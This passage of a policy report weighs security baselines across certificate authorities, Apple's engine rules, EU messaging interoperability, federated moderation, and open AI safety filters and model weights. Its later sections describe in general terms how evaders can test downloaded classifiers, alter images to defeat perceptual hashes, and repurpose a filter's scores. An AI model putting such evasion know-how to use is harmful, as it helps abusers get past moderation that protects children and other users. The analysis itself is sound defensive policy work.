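In September 2015, Google found a certificate for google.com in the public logs. It had never requested the certificate, which came from Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities. Symantec said its staff had issued it as a test, and reported 23 such certificates. Google quickly found more in the logs, and Symantec eventually acknowledged 164 others for registered addresses and 2,458 for unregistered ones. Google then required Symantec to log all its new certificates from June 2016.

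An independent researcher found further suspicious certificates in the logs in January 2017. This time the problem was with outside firms that Symantec had allowed to check applicants on its behalf. Google's engineers said the number of certificates in question had grown from 127 to at least 30,000. Symantec called that figure exaggerated and said it had wrongly issued only 127. Google replied that Symantec had supervised the firms so poorly that nobody could rely on their checks.

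Symantec had issued about 30% of all valid certificates in 2015. Removing it overnight would have cut people off from a large part of the web, so Google did it in stages. In April 2018 Chrome began rejecting Symantec's oldest certificates, and in October 2018 it began rejecting all those issued from Symantec's old systems. Symantec sold the business to a competitor, DigiCert, which issued replacements from systems that the browsers still trusted. Mozilla followed a similar timetable but postponed its last step because more than 1% of the million most popular websites had not yet replaced their certificates.

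The process took about 19 months from Google's first proposal in March 2017. A small participant is much easier to expel than one that millions of people depend on. When hackers broke into DigiNotar, a small Dutch authority, in 2011 and issued false certificates, the main browsers dropped it within days of the discovery, and it was bankrupt within a month.

### Enforceable baselines and fair ones

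Symantec's removal depended on three conditions. First, outsiders could check compliance by comparing the certificates in the logs with the rules. Without the logs, Google might have had to accept Symantec's first count of 23. Second, browser makers could enforce the rules, because a certificate is nearly worthless if browsers reject it. Third, they could withdraw trust in stages, with other authorities ready to take over.

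Apple's baseline has the same three features, at least on paper. Its test scores and deadlines are measurable, Apple decides which engines may run, and it could withdraw its permission. Yet Apple hasn't admitted any rival engine. These features make a baseline enforceable, but they don't prevent the enforcer from using it to protect its own business.

A security baseline becomes a means of exclusion when it keeps a rival that is as safe as the incumbent from reaching users. Apple's memory-safety requirement could exclude an engine for a good reason, but its requirement for a separate European app would exclude secure and insecure engines alike. The conditions also apply only to companies that want to use another engine, so Apple doesn't have to show that WebKit would meet them. If Apple had to meet every condition itself, it would have less reason to impose ones that add work without improving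 security.

The certificate system has such conflicts too. Google runs its own certificate authority, so it had an interest in the field it helped to police. But the evidence against Symantec was public, Symantec could respond openly, and Mozilla and Apple made their own decisions. On the iPhone, by contrast, Apple writes the conditions, decides who meets them and competes with the applicants.

A government could keep the useful conditions but no longer let Apple decide which engines meet them. An independent laboratory could test every engine, including WebKit, against the same security requirements, and Apple could keep the power to suspend an engine in an emergency, subject to a quick review. This would cost money and take time, and a regulator that understands browsers less well than Apple might miss dangers. But the European exception already obliges Apple to justify its measures, so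 the Commission could begin by asking it to justify each condition separately.

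## Social media and messaging: required interoperability and its safety costs

The Digital Markets Act has not brought a rival browser engine to the iPhone in Europe, but because of it, outside messaging apps have been able to connect to WhatsApp there since November 2025. Social media and messaging therefore offer some experience of a required interface in use, along with a longer record of interfaces that companies and volunteers opened by choice, including the one behind the Cambridge Analytica scandal.

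### Why people stay on services they dislike

A social network becomes more useful to each member as more people join, which economists call a network effect. Kirkwood and Killock (2025) write in *Making Platforms Accountable Empowering Users & Creating Safety* that there is little value in being on Facebook if you have no friends there. This can keep people on a service that nearly all of them would like to leave.

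Suppose a woman has 100 friends on a network, and reaching each of them is worth $1 a month to her. Leaving friends aside, a new network is worth $20 a month more to her than the old one. If she moves alone, she gains $20 and loses $100, so she stays, and her friends stay for the same reason. If the two networks could exchange posts, she could move alone, still reach her friends and gain the $20. Tang's figures on students and TikTok show the same trap.

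People are more trapped by social networks than by messaging apps, according to *It's time for the European Union to rethink personal social networking* (2024), a paper from the Brussels think tank Bruegel. A message goes to one person or a small group, so people can keep several messaging apps and open whichever one a friend uses. But people share holiday photos with all their friends at once, and few want to post the same album on four networks.

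Data portability gives users a copy of their data to take elsewhere. European law already requires this of the largest platforms, but Bruegel argues that it does little for competition between social networks because a user's friends stay behind. Interoperability goes further by letting people on different services keep talking to each other.

Federated networks have interoperability built in. On networks that use ActivityPub, a public standard from 2018, each account belongs to a server, like an email address, and the servers pass posts to one another. Mastodon is the best-known software for running such a server. A user who moves to another Mastodon server can bring followers but not old posts. The AT Protocol, which Bluesky developed, separates a person's identity and posts from the company that hosts them, so the person can move both to another host.

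A copy of someone's data can end up with a careless recipient, who may keep it for years. A live connection also lets strangers reach that person for as long as it stays open.

### What Europe requires of WhatsApp

Article 7 of the Digital Markets Act requires a gatekeeper to connect its messaging service, free of charge, to any rival in the EU that asks, with the duties phased in over time. So far it covers WhatsApp and Messenger, both owned by Meta. Meta has to publish its technical and commercial terms and meet a reasonable request within three months, according to the European Commission's *Messaging Interoperability*.

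| Function | Deadline for WhatsApp | First outside app |
|---|---|---|
| Messages and files between two people | 7 March 2024 | November 2025 |
| Group chats | 7 September 2025 | December 2026 |
| Voice and video calls | 7 September 2027 | None yet |

Meta's duty depends on a request from a rival, so the gaps of 20 and 15 months don't prove that it broke the law. Meta said it would add group chats once its partners were ready.

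As a security baseline, the Act requires a connected service to preserve the level of security that the gatekeeper gives its own users, including end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender's and recipient's devices read a message. The gatekeeper can add protective measures if they are strictly necessary and proportionate. Smaller services don't have to connect. Signal and Threema, two apps known for privacy, have said they won't, citing security and privacy, according to Avaz's *WhatsApp sada omogućava korisnicima iz EU slanje poruka na neke druge aplikacije*.

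The two apps that did connect are Haiket and BirdyChat, a Latvian work-chat app since renamed Balsio. BirdyChat opened to the public in May 2026 with 50,000 people on its waiting list (PPC Land, *BirdyChat opens to 50k waitlist with WhatsApp interoperability in Europe*, 2026). In December, Meta's *Messaging Interoperability* (2026) announced that Balsio was the first to offer group chats. About a third of the messages Balsio's users sent over six months went to WhatsApp contacts, according to company figures in appgefahren's *WhatsApp öffnet Gruppenchats für Drittanbieter-Apps*. This suggests people who have the connection use it, but it doesn't show how many people have it.

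Engadget's *Meta opens up WhatsApp group chats to third-party EU message apps* explains that outside apps must serve users in the EU, offer end-to-end encryption and go through Meta's approval process. WhatsApp users have to turn on messaging with these apps and can turn it off again. That protects people who don't want messages from unfamiliar apps, but it also weakens interoperability as a remedy for network effects. If only ten of a person's 100 WhatsApp contacts turn it on, that person can reach only those ten after leaving for Balsio.

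The connection has already created one small safety problem. According to Punto Informatico's *WhatsApp*, someone you have blocked on WhatsApp can message you from an outside app if they know your phone number, so you have to block them again. Disappearing messages also don't work across the connection. Meta says users can block and report people on outside apps just as they would anyone on WhatsApp, and can choose who may add them to a mixed group.

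Meta has published no figures on how much spam or abuse crosses the connection. Only two small apps are connected, so a lack of reported harm would be weak evidence of what would happen if a large service joined.

### Why social networks were left out

In 2020 the European Commission considered requiring social networks to interoperate, but the final law applies this duty only to messaging services. In April 2026, the Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) concluded that it was "too early" to extend the duty to social networks. The Commission also said the messaging rule was too new to draw final conclusions from. A study for the Commission had found that linking social networks would be technically harder than linking messaging services, and that users and businesses showed limited demand for it. According to MLex's *Social media platform interoperability not a priority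 for users, EU study says* (2026), the study also warned that interoperability could further entrench already strong companies.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected in *European Commission Chooses to Keep EU Users Locked Up Behind Big Tech's Gates* (2026) that waiting strengthens the incumbents. Bruegel had already answered part of the point about demand by arguing that nobody will found a network that needs a connection to Facebook while Facebook can refuse one, so the lack of applicants is weak evidence of who would apply if they had the right. This explains the missing companies well, but it explains users' limited interest less well, unless people undervalue something they have never had.

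Bruegel would also require every network to get a licence before connecting. Applicants would have to show that they comply with EU law on privacy and online safety, and a regulator could later fine them or revoke the licence. Authorised reviewers supervised by the Commission, rather than Facebook, would decide which networks get a licence. Apple, by contrast, judges rival browser engines itself.

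### Joining two encrypted services

In *One Protocol to Rule Them All?* (2023), Jenny Blessing and Ross Anderson distinguish between delivering an encrypted message from one service to another and handling everything that follows. Delivery is manageable. Both apps have to use compatible encryption, because if WhatsApp's server decrypted each message and re-encrypted it for another service, WhatsApp could read it. Meta's engineers said in 2024 that outside apps should use the Signal protocol, which WhatsApp already uses, or show that their own is equally secure.

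The harder problems are identity, keys, metadata and abuse.

Suppose Alice uses WhatsApp and Bruno uses Balsio. To encrypt a message to Bruno, Alice's phone needs his public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message that only Bruno can decrypt. Her phone gets the key from a directory that one of the companies runs. A dishonest operator could supply its own key, read the message and encrypt it again for Bruno. Alice and Bruno could detect this by comparing codes on their phones, but few people do. A public log of keys can also expose the substitution, much as certificate logs exposed Symantec's improperly issued certificates, but both companies would have to support it.

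The two services also have to agree on who Bruno is. WhatsApp identifies people by phone number, while Balsio lets them use a work email address. An impostor could register an address similar to Bruno's, and Alice might trust the message because it appears in her usual app.

Encryption doesn't hide metadata, such as who wrote to whom and when. When both people use WhatsApp, one company has this information, but a conversation between services can reveal it to two. Meta lets an outside app connect directly to WhatsApp's servers or route its traffic through its own server. The second option can keep some information about the outside app's users' devices from Meta. But Meta's engineers warned that it also removes technical signals they use to recognise spammers and scammers, so better privacy for those users could weaken spam protection for people on WhatsApp.

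These signals matter because the service can't read encrypted messages and has to recognise spammers by their behaviour. Suppose a spammer pays $2 for a phone number and sends 200 messages before WhatsApp bans the account, or one cent per message. If a connected service offers accounts for ten cents each and also bans them after 200 messages, the cost falls to a twentieth of a cent per message. WhatsApp could limit all messages from that service, but this would also affect the service's honest users. The added risk depends largely on how carefully the laxest connected service checks its accounts.

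Abuse reports pose a similar problem. Meta designed a system for Messenger in which the server stamps each encrypted message without reading it. If the recipient reports the message, the stamp proves that the text is genuine. When a message passes between two services, the company that receives the report may not be able to ban the sender, and the company that can ban the sender may not trust the other's evidence. Someone also has to decide which company's rules apply.

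Internet standards bodies have made more progress on encryption than on these questions. In 2023 the Internet Engineering Task Force published Messaging Layer Security, a protocol for encrypted groups. It arranges members in a tree, so the number of steps needed to replace the group's keys when someone leaves can grow with the logarithm of the group's size. For 1,000 members, that means about ten steps instead of roughly 1,000. The protocol relies on a separate service to confirm each member's identity. The More Instant Messaging Interoperability working group is building on the protocol with common message formats and rules for passing messages between providers. A shared format can carry an abuse report but can't ensure that the company receiving it acts on it.

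Whether connected messaging is less safe depends on what people would use otherwise. If Alice and Bruno would both use WhatsApp, the connection adds a second company that could make mistakes. But even an imperfect connection is safer than ordinary text messages, which have no end-to-end encryption.

### Cambridge Analytica and the missing baseline

Facebook once had a much more open interface, which let outside developers collect data from people who installed their apps and, with some limits, from those people's friends. Around 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University, used it for a personality quiz that about 270,000 people installed. He passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, against Facebook's rules. Facebook later estimated that data on up to 87 million people may have been improperly shared, or more than 300 for each person who installed the app.

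Facebook had a written baseline but didn't effectively check whether developers followed it. When a newspaper reported the transfer in December 2015, Facebook demanded that the data be deleted and accepted written assurances that it had been. Unlike Google, which could check Symantec's claims in public logs, Facebook couldn't verify the deletion, because nobody outside Cambridge Analytica could see how many copies of the data existed.

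In April 2014 Facebook announced that it would stop apps from collecting data about users' friends, but it gave existing apps another year. The change protected people from later apps but couldn't recover data that apps had already collected. A mistake in opening an interface can therefore be as hard to reverse as publishing a file. In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission imposed a $5 billion penalty on Facebook for privacy violations that went beyond this case.

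The extent of the political harm is less clear. Britain's data protection regulator examined the company's records and reported in 2020 that its methods were mostly well known and used commonly available technology. People lost privacy whether or not the advertisements changed any votes.

The case is a strong argument against an interface that lets one person give away other people's data, but a weaker one against interoperability itself, because a company can pass messages between two people who want to talk without handing over profiles of their friends.

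### Utah's law and the American bills

The *Utah Digital Choice Act* (2025) is meant to open social networks without repeating this failure. Since 1 July 2026, it has required social media companies to provide an interface through which users can share their data, including their connections, posts and reactions, with other services they choose. Companies must use an open protocol, but the law doesn't specify which one.

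A company may not share a user's data through the interface without that user's consent. An amended version of the law, effective 1 July 2027, makes clear that this also applies when the data is part of a friend's list of connections, which is the protection Facebook's users lacked. But the law defines a user as somebody located in Utah, so, read literally, the rule wouldn't protect a friend in Nevada.

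The security baseline is vaguer. Social media companies must "reasonably secure" the data they receive. Other recipients need only protect it in line with their own privacy notices and security practices, so a careless recipient can largely set its own standard. The fine is up to $2,500 for each violation, which would hardly matter to a large company if the state counted one faulty interface as a single violation. If it counted 100,000 affected users separately, the total could reach $250 million.

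The amended law also does less for people who want to leave a platform than Tang's description suggested. It no longer lists other people's reactions to a user's posts among the data companies must share, and it does not require any company to accept incoming data. TikTok would therefore not have to show a departed user's new posts to the friends who stayed. The law is closer to data portability with continuous updates than to Europe's messaging rule.

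Legislators in Virginia, South Dakota, New York, California and New Hampshire were considering similar measures in early 2026, according to *Your State Government Has a Friend Request Pending* (Stout, 2026), which is critical of the bills. The California sponsor planned to model his bill on Utah's, according to *California Looks at Utah Approach to Online Data* (Oxford, 2026).

Congress has moved more slowly. Senators first proposed the ACCESS Act in 2019. The latest version, the U.S. Senate's *Augmenting Compatibility and Competition by Enabling Service Switching Act* (2025), would require large platforms to make their data portable and their services interoperable. Three senators from both parties introduced it on 7 May 2025, and the Senate referred it to a committee. PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation, lists no roll-call votes on it.

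Its baseline is stricter than Utah's in one respect. According to PolicyRisk's summary, companies that receive data through the interface would have to secure it and could use it only to protect privacy or security, or to keep the services working together. A political consultancy couldn't lawfully use such data to profile voters but, as with Facebook's own rules, enforcement would depend on someone discovering the violation.

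### Abuse on federated networks

In federated networks such as Mastodon, thousands of operators connect their servers without a central company to set the rules. Each server has its own moderators, who can delete posts, suspend accounts or block another server completely. Servers also store copies of images that their users receive from other servers, so an administrator can end up storing illegal material uploaded elsewhere.

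For *Child Safety on Federated Social Media* (2023), David Thiel and Renée DiResta of the Stanford Internet Observatory searched Mastodon for child abuse material. Over two days they collected about 325,000 public posts from 25 of the largest servers and used PhotoDNA to compare the images with known images of child abuse. They found 112 matches, or about one for every 2,900 posts, the first within about five minutes. They also found 554 items that Google's image classifier rated as explicit with the highest confidence and that had tags or keywords common among people who trade such material.

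The study shows a serious failure of moderation, but it doesn't measure how much of that failure federation caused. Thiel and DiResta had no comparable sample from a centralised network, and two days on the largest servers can't represent thousands of others. Large companies typically scan images before or soon after users post them, while many volunteers had no tool for this. Part of the problem was therefore a lack of abuse-detection tools, which servers could share.

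Connected servers also expose one another to spam. In February 2024, attackers automatically created accounts on small servers, many of which let anyone register and had no active moderators, and used them to send spam across the network, including to well-run servers. Mastodon's developers then changed the software so that a server with open registration starts requiring approval for new accounts if no moderator has been active for a week. This is a sensible baseline, but it depends on administrators installing the update, and those of neglected servers are the least likely to do so.

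### Blocking between servers

Moderators on federated networks can block a dangerous server, a defence that software maintainers lack. In July 2019 Gab, a social network popular with the far right, switched to Mastodon's software, which would have let its users contact people on other servers. Many server administrators and some app developers blocked Gab without needing a central authority to decide the matter. The blocks limited Gab's reach but did not shut it down. It kept its own users and later stopped connecting to other servers.

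Carl Colglazier, Nathan TeBlunthuis and Aaron Shaw studied such blocks more systematically in *The Effects of Group Sanctions on Participation and Toxicity* (2024). They compared accounts affected by a block with similar unaffected accounts, before and after each block. Activity fell among affected accounts on the blocked servers but not on the blocking servers. They found no evidence that the toxicity of messages changed on either side.

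Blocking therefore seems to protect a community without much reducing its own activity, but it doesn't seem to improve anyone's behaviour. It also cuts off users who did nothing wrong. If 20 of a server's 1,000 users harass people elsewhere, blocking the server cuts off the other 980 too. Some of them can move to another server, which is easier on a federated network than leaving Facebook, but they first have to realise that their server has been blocked.

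Kirkwood and Killock, who write for the campaign group Open Rights Group, present Mastodon and Bluesky as evidence that communities can govern themselves and try safer moderation. The studies support the more limited claim that a community can protect itself reasonably well if it has active moderators. Communities without them can cause trouble for everyone connected to them.

### When people disagree about who the attacker is

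The terms "attacker" and "defender" fit some of these harms well, because nearly everyone agrees that spammers, people who share child abuse images and operators who secretly substitute encryption keys are attackers. For these harms, one can ask whether an interface extends attackers' reach more than it protects defenders, and a baseline can include specific duties.

In other cases, people on both sides think they are defending something. Administrators who blocked Gab thought they were protecting their users from harassment, while many Gab users saw the blocks as censorship. Sexualised drawings of children are legal in Japan but illegal in some other countries, so foreign administrators may feel obliged to block a server that complies with its own country's law. Kogan's quiz used the same kind of access that other academics used for research. A single measure of whether openness favours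 defence would require choosing a side in each of these disputes.

Harassment is an especially awkward problem because the same interface helps both the target and her harassers. A woman harassed by strangers on one network can move to a better-moderated one without losing her friends, but her harassers can also move to a network that won't ban them and keep writing to her from there. No patch will fix this, so her protection depends on whether she or her new network can refuse messages from the harassers' network.

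A government that requires interoperability therefore has to preserve a right to refuse connections, although a dominant company could use that right to shut out competitors. A network where discussion is calm may have good reason to block more posts from one where posts are often angry, but Facebook could give the same reason for blocking a promising rival. Bruegel suggests that the dominant company should have to prove that each restriction is strictly necessary to benefit users, and that technical experts should monitor for discrimination. Users and small networks would not have to justify whom they block.

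## Open safety tools: whether publishing a filter helps those it should stop

Tang wants to publish abuse-detection tools, arguing that they don't make any AI model more capable. The volunteers who run Mastodon servers could use these tools. But even if Tang's argument is right, evaders could also download a filter and test their material against it until something gets through.

### How software recognises a known image

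The most established tools look for copies of images already identified as illegal. A hash function turns a file into a short string of characters, and the same file always gives the same string. A service can therefore compare uploads with a list of hashes without storing any abuse images itself. *Separating fact from fiction*, by the IWF, a British charity that works to remove such material, notes that computers already use hashes like SHA-256 to secure passwords and check files.

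SHA-256 finds only exact copies, because changing one pixel changes the whole hash. Services therefore also use perceptual hashes, which describe how a picture looks. PDQ, which Facebook published in 2019, shrinks an image to a small grey square, measures its broad patterns of light and dark, and reduces them to 256 ones and zeros. Facebook suggested treating two images as a match if their hashes differ in at most 31 places. Random hashes would differ in about 128 places, give or take 8, so they would almost never match. Hashes of real photographs are more alike than random hashes, so false matches are more likely. A stricter limit reduces false matches but misses more altered copies.

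PhotoDNA, which Microsoft developed with the computer scientist Hany Farid in 2009, works on the same principle, but Microsoft keeps the algorithm secret. Approved organisations pay nothing to use it, but a volunteer still needs Microsoft's approval.

The secrecy has not held up well. By 2021, outsiders had published descriptions of how PhotoDNA works. That year Apple announced a plan to check photos on iPhones against a list of known abuse images, and within two weeks someone had extracted the hashing algorithm from the phone's software. Others soon produced unrelated images with the same hash. Apple later dropped the plan.

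In 2022, researchers at Imperial College London tested several perceptual hashing algorithms, including PDQ. They could alter more than 99.9% of the test images so that the hashes no longer matched but the pictures looked much the same. They didn't need to know how the algorithms worked, only what hashes came out. They estimated that a matching threshold loose enough to catch the altered copies could wrongly flag more than a billion images a day. An evader therefore gains less from reading the code than from having a copy to test images against, and publishing the algorithm gives everyone a copy.

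Most people who share these images probably don't go to such trouble. Thiel and DiResta's search of Mastodon with PhotoDNA still found known images, although the tool's workings were no longer secret by then.

### Shared lists and their mistakes

A hash algorithm can only detect files if it has a list of hashes to compare them with. In 2017 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, whose members share hashes of terrorist images and videos. When one company identifies a video, the others can find copies of it without receiving the file. Each member decides whether to remove a match.

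Human rights groups object that outsiders can't see what is on the forum's list. At first the list mostly covered organisations under United Nations sanctions. Critics said this directed attention towards Islamist groups and away from the far right. An execution video also has the same hash whether a recruiter posts it or a journalist posts it as evidence. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek called such arrangements "content cartels", because a few companies can decide together what disappears from much of the internet.

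Someone at Meta wrongly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to the company's own list, and Facebook then automatically removed copies of it. According to Meta's Oversight Board, which ruled on the case in 2022, 215 people appealed and 98% of them won, but the cartoon stayed on the list until the Board took up the case. If several companies share a list, a user can appeal to the platform that removed the post but typically cannot get the entry corrected for the others.

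Publishing PDQ does not address these objections, because the mistakes are in the list. Publishing the list would show offenders which of their files companies already recognise. A better remedy is to let an independent auditor inspect the entries and the files behind them, and to require a review of the shared entry after a single successful appeal.

Companies also share other clues, such as the accounts and web addresses that offenders use. By the end of 2025, members of Lantern, a child-safety programme, had shared more than two million signals, which supported over 350,000 enforcement actions, according to the Tech Coalition's *2025 Transparency report*. These totals show that companies use the programme, but they don't show how often companies punished the wrong person.

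### Tools for services without a safety team

Hash matching can't detect a newly generated image or a threatening message, and a small service also needs software for deciding what to do with anything it detects. ROOST tries to supply tools for both detection and these decisions. It started in February 2025 with $27 million from Google, OpenAI, Discord, Roblox and others, according to Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer*.

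ROOST's first two products were originally proprietary. François (2025), ROOST's president, explains in *ROOST in Review* that Discord donated Osprey, which applies a platform's rules to a stream of events, and that ROOST acquired Coop, which organises human review, from the company Cove. According to ROOST's *Coop 1.0*, the current version of Coop can also report child abuse material directly to the US clearing house for such reports. One adopter with tens of millions of users estimated that it had cut its annual spending on safety tools by about 95%.

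Bluesky uses Osprey to process more than 45 million events a day, which lead to over 100,000 enforcement actions. Chang reports in *How Bluesky Transformed their Safety Operations with Osprey* that Bluesky's analysts can now write rules without an engineer and produce 22 a month, up from 13. One rule, about 20 lines long, catches new accounts from certain countries that advertise T-shirts through known spam domains. Anyone can read Osprey's code, but Bluesky chooses the countries and domains and can change them in minutes.

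Openness has also brought in some outside help. In *Osprey 1.1.0*, Shen thanks ten first-time contributors to the software. All these figures come from ROOST, and they show that services use the tools, but not that users are safer.

### Filters that read the rules

A conventional classifier learns from thousands of labelled examples, and its owner has to retrain it when the rules change. gpt-oss-safeguard instead reads a policy that the user supplies with each text, so a gaming forum can define cheating and change the definition the next day. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the model as an open-weight version of the approach behind Safety Reasoner, an internal OpenAI tool. Tang has made the stronger claim that the release opened the engine that protects hundreds of millions of people.

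The internal tool also performs better on at least one test. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives Safety Reasoner 52.2% and the larger open model 46.3% on a test that counts an answer as correct only if the model applies every policy correctly. Even a model that judged each of seven policies correctly 90% of the time, independently, would score only 48% on such a test. On two public tests, the open model and Safety Reasoner were about equal. OpenAI also warns that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard, which is expensive to run on everything. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to choose what Safety Reasoner examines.

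Open filters released in 2026 are often smaller. The French company Mistral published Shieldstral in August, and its *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) says the model runs on a single graphics processor with 16 gigabytes of memory. An operator asks it a question such as "Does this content promote physical violence?" and supplies the text or image. The model assigns one number, *z*, to "yes" and another to "no", and the software converts them into a score:

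score = e^(*z*yes) / (e^(*z*yes) + e^(*z*no)).

If "yes" leads by 1, the score is 0.73. A children's service might remove everything that scores above 0.5, while a forum for crime writers might set the threshold at 0.9.

Tests of such filters often use F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged items that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful items that the filter flags). On a public set of chatbot conversations, Shieldstral scored 84.1%, the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model 79.8% and Meta's Llama Guard 4 51.0%, according to Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*. But on one multilingual test, Shieldstral scored 70.3% and gpt-oss-safeguard 83.9%. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, conclude that a small adaptive model can match or beat much larger ones with fixed categories.

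These results may overstate how well the models follow an operator's rules. Ponak points out in *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community* that a model can do well on a test because its built-in judgement happens to agree with the policy, and then fail when a service sets an unusual policy.

### Independent tests

In *BELLS-O* (2026), Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia compared 33 systems from 17 developers, none of which employed the researchers. In content moderation, the best specialised filters detected 93–96% of harmful items, about as many as the best general-purpose models, and typically ran about five times faster. But the researchers had removed borderline cases from their set of harmful requests, so the test was easier than moderating a real social network.

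Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, used real posts from Bluesky. Two of the researchers labelled each post under Bluesky's policy, and a third settled disagreements. These were the results for 1,000 random posts:

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (open weights) | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 3.5 (closed) | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
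| GPT-5.6 (closed) | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Bluesky's own moderation | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

Gemma 4, a general-purpose model that anyone can download, had more than twice the F1 score of Bluesky's moderation, which relies partly on a commercial vendor's classifier. Bluesky's system missed most harmful posts in this sample but flagged no harmless ones, whereas more than half of Gemma's flags were wrong. If a million posts a day resembled the sample, Gemma would find about 18,000 harmful ones and wrongly flag about 25,000 others. Despite its higher score, it would therefore be more useful for choosing which posts human moderators review than for removing posts automatically. Only 27 of the 1,000 posts were harmful, so all these rates are imprecise.

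A specialised safety model can also do worse than a general one. Llama Guard got an F1 score of 0.14, compared with 0.44 for the general model it was built from, and giving it Bluesky's full policy didn't close the gap. More detailed rules raised the general models' F1 scores by up to 25%, so a small service that downloads a model still has to write a good policy.

The study also shows that outsiders don't always need a filter's code to audit it. Majumdar and colleagues could measure Bluesky's partly closed system because Bluesky publishes its posts and its moderation labels.

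Child-abuse filters are harder to audit because outsiders generally can't lawfully hold the images needed to test them, so little is publicly known about these tools. REPHRAIN's *Evaluation Report* describes how the British research centre examined five government-funded prototypes for encrypted services, in what it believed was the first independent public evaluation of its kind. Safe Online's *Evaluating AI Tools with Ethics, Fairness, and Purpose in Mind* reports that existing tools often perform worse for victims from under-represented backgrounds. In November 2026 ROOST announced a study of such gaps in accuracy, led by the researcher Rebecca Portnoff, according to a summary on ROOST's *Coop for Kyodo* page.

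### Evasion against uptake

Evaders can test even a secret filter by uploading material and seeing what gets through, but each attempt may lose them their account or lead to a police report. They can test a downloaded filter in private as many times as they like. Mistral acknowledges that disguised text can make Shieldstral less reliable, and gpt-oss-safeguard's visible reasoning may help evaders as well as moderators.

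Whether publication is still worthwhile depends on how many more services start to use a filter. Suppose large services receive 90% of abusive uploads and use a secret filter that catches 90% of them, or 81% of the total. A published filter catches only 60% because evaders practise on it, but small services that receive another 8% of the uploads adopt it. Their adoption adds 4.8 percentage points, bringing the total to 85.8%. If the large services replaced their secret filter with the published one, the total would fall to 58.8%.

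Evaders might also learn something about the secret filter from the published one. In this example, the gain disappears if the large services' detection rate falls from 90% to below 84.7%. A company can reduce this risk by publishing a filter separate from the one it relies on, which is roughly what OpenAI did. The benefit of publishing could also be larger than the example suggests, since offenders are likely to move to services without a filter.

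Only services that choose to run a filter get these benefits. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes Mistral's release as one of several attempts to add safeguards to open models from outside. But someone who runs a model at home to produce abusive material can leave the filter out.

### Turning a filter around

A hash function can't generate new abuse material, but a researcher has reconstructed blurred versions of some images from their PhotoDNA hashes. That is another reason to keep hash lists private.

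Language-model filters need more care, because some can still write text. OpenAI built gpt-oss-safeguard from its open gpt-oss models and tested how safe it was when used as a chatbot. On a difficult set of requests about non-violent crime, the smaller version gave unsafe answers about 41% of the time, compared with 34% for the original model. The filter is somewhat less safe on these requests, but anyone could already download the original. OpenAI added no biological or cybersecurity data in training, so it concluded that its earlier worst-case estimates for gpt-oss also applied to the filter.

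Shieldstral normally answers only "yes" or "no", but someone could use its score to select another model's most harmful output. The other model must already be able to produce such output, so the filter adds less than the generator does. For most text filters, then, the narrow claim is roughly right about capability. Assuming the same of a classifier trained directly on abuse images would be riskier, because its weights might retain traces of them. François wrote at the end of 2025 that some of the most urgently needed open tools for child safety were still unavailable.

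### What to publish and what to keep

Kerckhoffs's distinction between design and key applies to filters too. For hash matching, PDQ is the design and the list of known images is the key. For a policy-based classifier, the weights are the design, and the key is the exact question, the threshold and any other signals the service uses, such as the age of an account.

The analogy is imperfect because someone with the weights can look for material that gets through under many plausible questions and thresholds, and may not need to know which ones a service uses. Local secrets therefore work better if the service combines several filters, changes its settings often and doesn't immediately reveal which filter caught a post, which makes the filter more like Swire's hidden camera than his covered pit.

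Under those conditions, an open filter with private settings is usually better than a fully secret one for services that would otherwise have no filter, especially against people who make little effort to evade detection. A secret filter may be better for a large company that already has one, updates it quickly and faces organised spammers who would test any public copy. That company can still publish its error rates and allow an independent audit.

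Small services may find it hardest to keep their settings private. ROOST offers ready-made rules called "policy packs", including one from OpenAI on teenagers' safety and one from the Christchurch Call Foundation on terrorist content (ROOST, 2026). These save inexperienced administrators from writing their own policies. But if hundreds of services use the same published rules with the same threshold, an evader can copy that setup and test against all of them at once.

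## Open AI weights tested against the conditions

An open filter adds little to what attackers can already do, but anyone who downloads a frontier model's weights gets the model's capabilities. Two papers discussed such releases before any open model could build serious cyberattacks, and the events of 2026 have tested the arguments in both.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, objected that research on the dangers of open weights often showed what a model could do without showing that people couldn't do it already. They proposed measuring marginal risk in six steps:

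1. Describe the threat and who would carry it out.
2. Find out how serious it is without open models.
3. Find out how well existing defences handle it.
4. Look for evidence of what open models add.
5. Work out how hard it would be to defend against that addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk in cyber security to be low at the time, and expected AI to help defenders too. They were more worried about sexual images of real people made without their consent, because open image generators had already added considerable risk and good defences were hard to find. None of their six steps covers what happens if a release turns out to be a mistake, although they did list the inability to withdraw weights as a distinctive feature of open models.

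Seger, Dreksler and colleagues were more sceptical in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). They accepted that openness had served ordinary software well, but expected the comparison with AI to weaken as models became more capable. Programmers can usually fix a software bug quickly, but developers may not know how to fix a dangerous behaviour in a model, and people who have downloaded the model can keep using the old version. They argued that the risks of publishing the weights could outweigh the benefits for some models that labs might soon build.

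That argument is about repairing the model. In cyber security, defenders can also repair the software that the model attacks, so a model that nobody can fix doesn't necessarily put them at a disadvantage.

### How soon open models catch up

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how long attackers would have to wait for an open substitute for a closed model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, matches each open model with an older closed model that performed about as well, then counts the months between their releases.

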